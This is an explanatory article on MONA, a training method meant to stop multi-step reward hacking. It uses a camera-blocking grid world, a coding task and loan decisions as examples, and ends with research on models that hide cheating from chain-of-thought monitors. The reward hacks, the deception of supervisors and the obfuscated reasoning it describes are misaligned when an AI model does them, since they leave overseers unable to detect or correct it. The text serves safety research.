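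In the coding task, the score for the tests served as the approval, since good tests matter only for the program that comes afterwards.

A theorem in the paper describes how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that training counts for that action. An action can affect every later state and reward in the episode, and ordinary training counts all those rewards, so the agent has a control incentive over all those states and rewards. MONA training counts only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has a control incentive over those two and the state they depend on, but over nothing later.

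The proof follows from which rewards the training counts, so it applies whether or not the supervisor would recognise a hack. But the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising to the person rating it. The theorem also covers only incentives from this training, so a model that had learned to pursue long plans elsewhere could still pursue them.

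### The camera and the boxes

Farquhar and colleagues tested longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a grid world based on an example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent pushes two boxes around a board of 16 squares with a hole in one corner. The designer wants one box in the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

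The agent gets 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. An episode lasts at most 50 moves. The researchers used a second reward to measure what the designer wants. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. The table scores some made-up attempts under both rewards.

| Behaviour | Moves | Measured reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one box into the hole | 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
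| Block the camera, then push in both boxes | 20 | 1.80 | −0.20 |
| The same, but as slowly as the limit allows | 50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

The second box adds 1 to the measured reward, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. No episode is that long, so blocking the camera gives a higher total whenever the agent has time to finish. Even the slowest successful hack scores 1.50, more than the 0.99 for an honest attempt that needs only one move.

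A larger penalty of 0.1 per move would make the honest attempt better than the 20-move hack, with a total reward of 0.4 compared with 0. But a designer would know to raise the penalty only after noticing the hack, and MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has noticed.

The researchers set the approval for each move to the value of the resulting state for an agent that behaves as intended. Suppose the agent is six moves from finishing honestly. A move toward the hole leaves five, so its approval is 0.95, and the 0.01 penalty for moving brings its score to 0.94. A first move toward blocking the camera might leave the agent seven moves from an honest finish, for a score of 0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92. With a one-step horizon, the agent compares only these scores, so it moves toward the hole.

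The same approval wouldn't prevent the hack if training summed rewards over the whole episode. Suppose the designer adds each change in this value to the agent's reward, as in potential-based shaping. The changes add up to −0.94 for every complete attempt, because the value is 0.94 at the start and 0 at the end. Honest behaviour then totals 0 and the 20-move hack totals 0.86, so the hack's lead is unchanged. With a one-step horizon, training never adds up the changes, so the supervisor's judgement can change what the agent learns to do.

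### Choosing the horizon

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. The agent then counts the rewards for the next few steps and the supervisor's approval of the state it reaches after them. In the grid world, with accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at short horizons and blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

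Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval to imitate a less reliable supervisor. In the example above, the good move scored only 0.02 more than the bad one, so even small errors could reverse their order. When the errors were larger, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it did so without hacking. With very inaccurate approval, the agent was worse at avoiding hacks than with no approval at all.

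They found those horizons by trying many and checking the agent's behaviour against the intended reward. A designer who can't recognise the hack can't do this. In a harder version of the grid world, the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. The hack took more steps, so longer horizons were safe. For a real agent, nobody knows how many steps the shortest unknown hack would take, so the designer has to guess cautiously.

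A shorter horizon isn't always safer or less effective. The paper gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that is better over two steps turns out worse later. As for safety, an agent might block the camera by accident while doing something else. If a second box were then beside the hole, a one-step horizon wouldn't prevent the agent from pushing it in, because doing so would earn 1 immediately.

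The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. If the coding assistant's whole repair counts as one step, a one-step horizon covers everything it does and gives no protection. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the supervisor can evaluate accurately. The step must also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable agent, the step might have to be short, leaving the supervisor with many to judge.

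### Why approval can't come from results

Approving an action after seeing its results brings back the flaws of the final reward, although it avoids relying on a supervisor's forecast, which can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The supervisor predicts whether the action would help if the supervisor took over | The agent learns only plans that the supervisor could carry out |
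| The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The prediction can be wrong |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It may foresee a hack and forecast a high reward without saying why |
| The supervisor takes over, and the result is scored | The agent can lead the supervisor to complete a hack unknowingly |
| The agent continues in a simulator, and the result is scored | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
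| The agent continues in the real environment, and the result is scored | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers recommend the second method for most purposes and used it in the coding task. It lets the agent carry out plans that the supervisor could not have thought of, as long as the supervisor can tell that each step is useful.

They also tested a version of the fourth method. In a task with simulated loan applications, ordinary training led a model to base its decisions on information it was supposed to ignore. MONA prevented this, but the problem returned when the approval was calculated by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision. The frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, but the agent could learn which actions led the frozen model to a high-scoring decision.

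Math-Shepherd and VinePPO are both unsuitable as approval because they score a step by the results of finishing the solution from that point.

### A follow-up with a learned supervisor

In the grid world, MONA's approval came from a program that already knew the intended behaviour. A real supervisor would be less reliable, and might itself be a trained model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Heath trained two simple models on recorded attempts, one to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict the hack, and used the first model's prediction minus the second's as the approval.

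| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the MONA team's released results. Heath did not repeat those training runs, so the rows don't independently confirm MONA's effect. The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it failed the task in about 88% of attempts. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera first. As Heath points out, longer training might have taught it either the task or the hack.

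The case for MONA therefore still rests mainly on the original experiments, which the researchers designed to make hacking possible and easy to detect. In one of them, Camera Dropbox, they started training with an agent that already knew the hack and always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. So MONA can't have worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce multi-step hacks, even when they would increase reward. In another task by Farquhar and colleagues, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The agents could have earned more by agreeing who would win each auction at a very low price. They sometimes tried this during ordinary training but never settled on it, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup, so the experiment provides little evidence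 about whether MONA would prevent such agreements.

### Objections to MONA

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. If the coding assistant writes code in one turn that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, it still receives a high immediate reward for passing the tests. Likewise, a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is rewarded for each flattering answer. Farquhar and colleagues reply that supervisors can usually detect a bad single step more easily than a bad plan spread over many steps. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it depends on steps being small enough to check. They recommend combining MONA with better ways of judging single steps.

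MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its supervisor doesn't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. A supervisor who judged that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Rejecting it would have had no benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good one. When the final reward is flawed, a surprising plan with a high score might be brilliant or a reward hack, and the supervisor may be unable to tell which. MONA is therefore most useful where people can't measure results well.

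An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its supervisor. Suppose an expert who took over a task would succeed 60% of the time with her usual next action. She correctly predicts that another action would raise this to 70% if she then continued as usual. The agent takes the better action and can make similar improvements at every later step, so it succeeds at least 70% of the time, while an agent that imitated the expert would succeed 60% of the time. The MONA paper proves that the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state if the approval equals the expert's true chance of success and training finds the best action each time.

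Real supervisors' errors, however, are unlikely to be random like those in the grid world. If a supervisor is always impressed by long explanations, the agent will learn to write them. The last section described how models learned to exploit such consistent errors in process reward models. MONA doesn't correct these errors, but it removes the agent's reason to act now so that the supervisor will make a mistake later. The researchers warn that letting an agent explain its action before the supervisor rates it could make single-step hacking more likely.

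Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They expect it to reduce performance somewhat, and they judged in 2025 that developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm. For now, they would increase monitoring first. They make an exception for cases where a developer can't accept even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. They expect this trade-off to change as agents become more capable and their plans harder to check, and they argue that researchers should study it before then.

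### Rewarding the reasoning that supervisors read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a supervisor another way to detect a bad plan. If training rewards good reasoning and penalises bad reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the bad plan or by no longer writing about it.

Suppose cheating on a test raises a model's reward by 0.3, and a monitor subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

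| Behaviour | Change in reward without the penalty | Change in reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task honestly | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat, and say so in the reasoning | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cheat, without saying so | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Without the penalty, a model that cheats has no reason to hide it in its reasoning, so the developer can find the cheating and fix the test. With the penalty, cheating raises the model's average reward only if its reasoning doesn't mention it. If the monitor also checked the model's actions and caught silent cheating with probability $q$, the average gain from silent cheating would be $0.3 - 0.5q$. This would still be positive unless the monitor caught at least 60% of cases.

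In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks more reliably than one that saw only the model's actions. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward and optimised strongly, the models often still cheated but no longer revealed it in their reasoning. As a result, the monitor's reports made training look more successful than it was.

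Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their own experiments, advising against ordinary full-horizon training that includes a monitor's score in the reward unless the developer can tolerate reasoning that conceals information. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

A one-step horizon helps when reasoning in one step leads to reward in a later one, because training doesn't credit the reasoning with that reward. It doesn't help when the model writes its reasoning and acts in the same step, because leaving the plan out of the reasoning is then a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent.

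OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show its automated graders a model's reasoning during training. This removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good, and it rules out scoring the reasoning with a process reward model. Some indirect pressure may remain because the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give harmless-looking answers could also change how it reasons. A developer who follows this practice can still reward an agent's tool calls and edits turn by turn, and use the reasoning only for monitoring that does not affect the reward.
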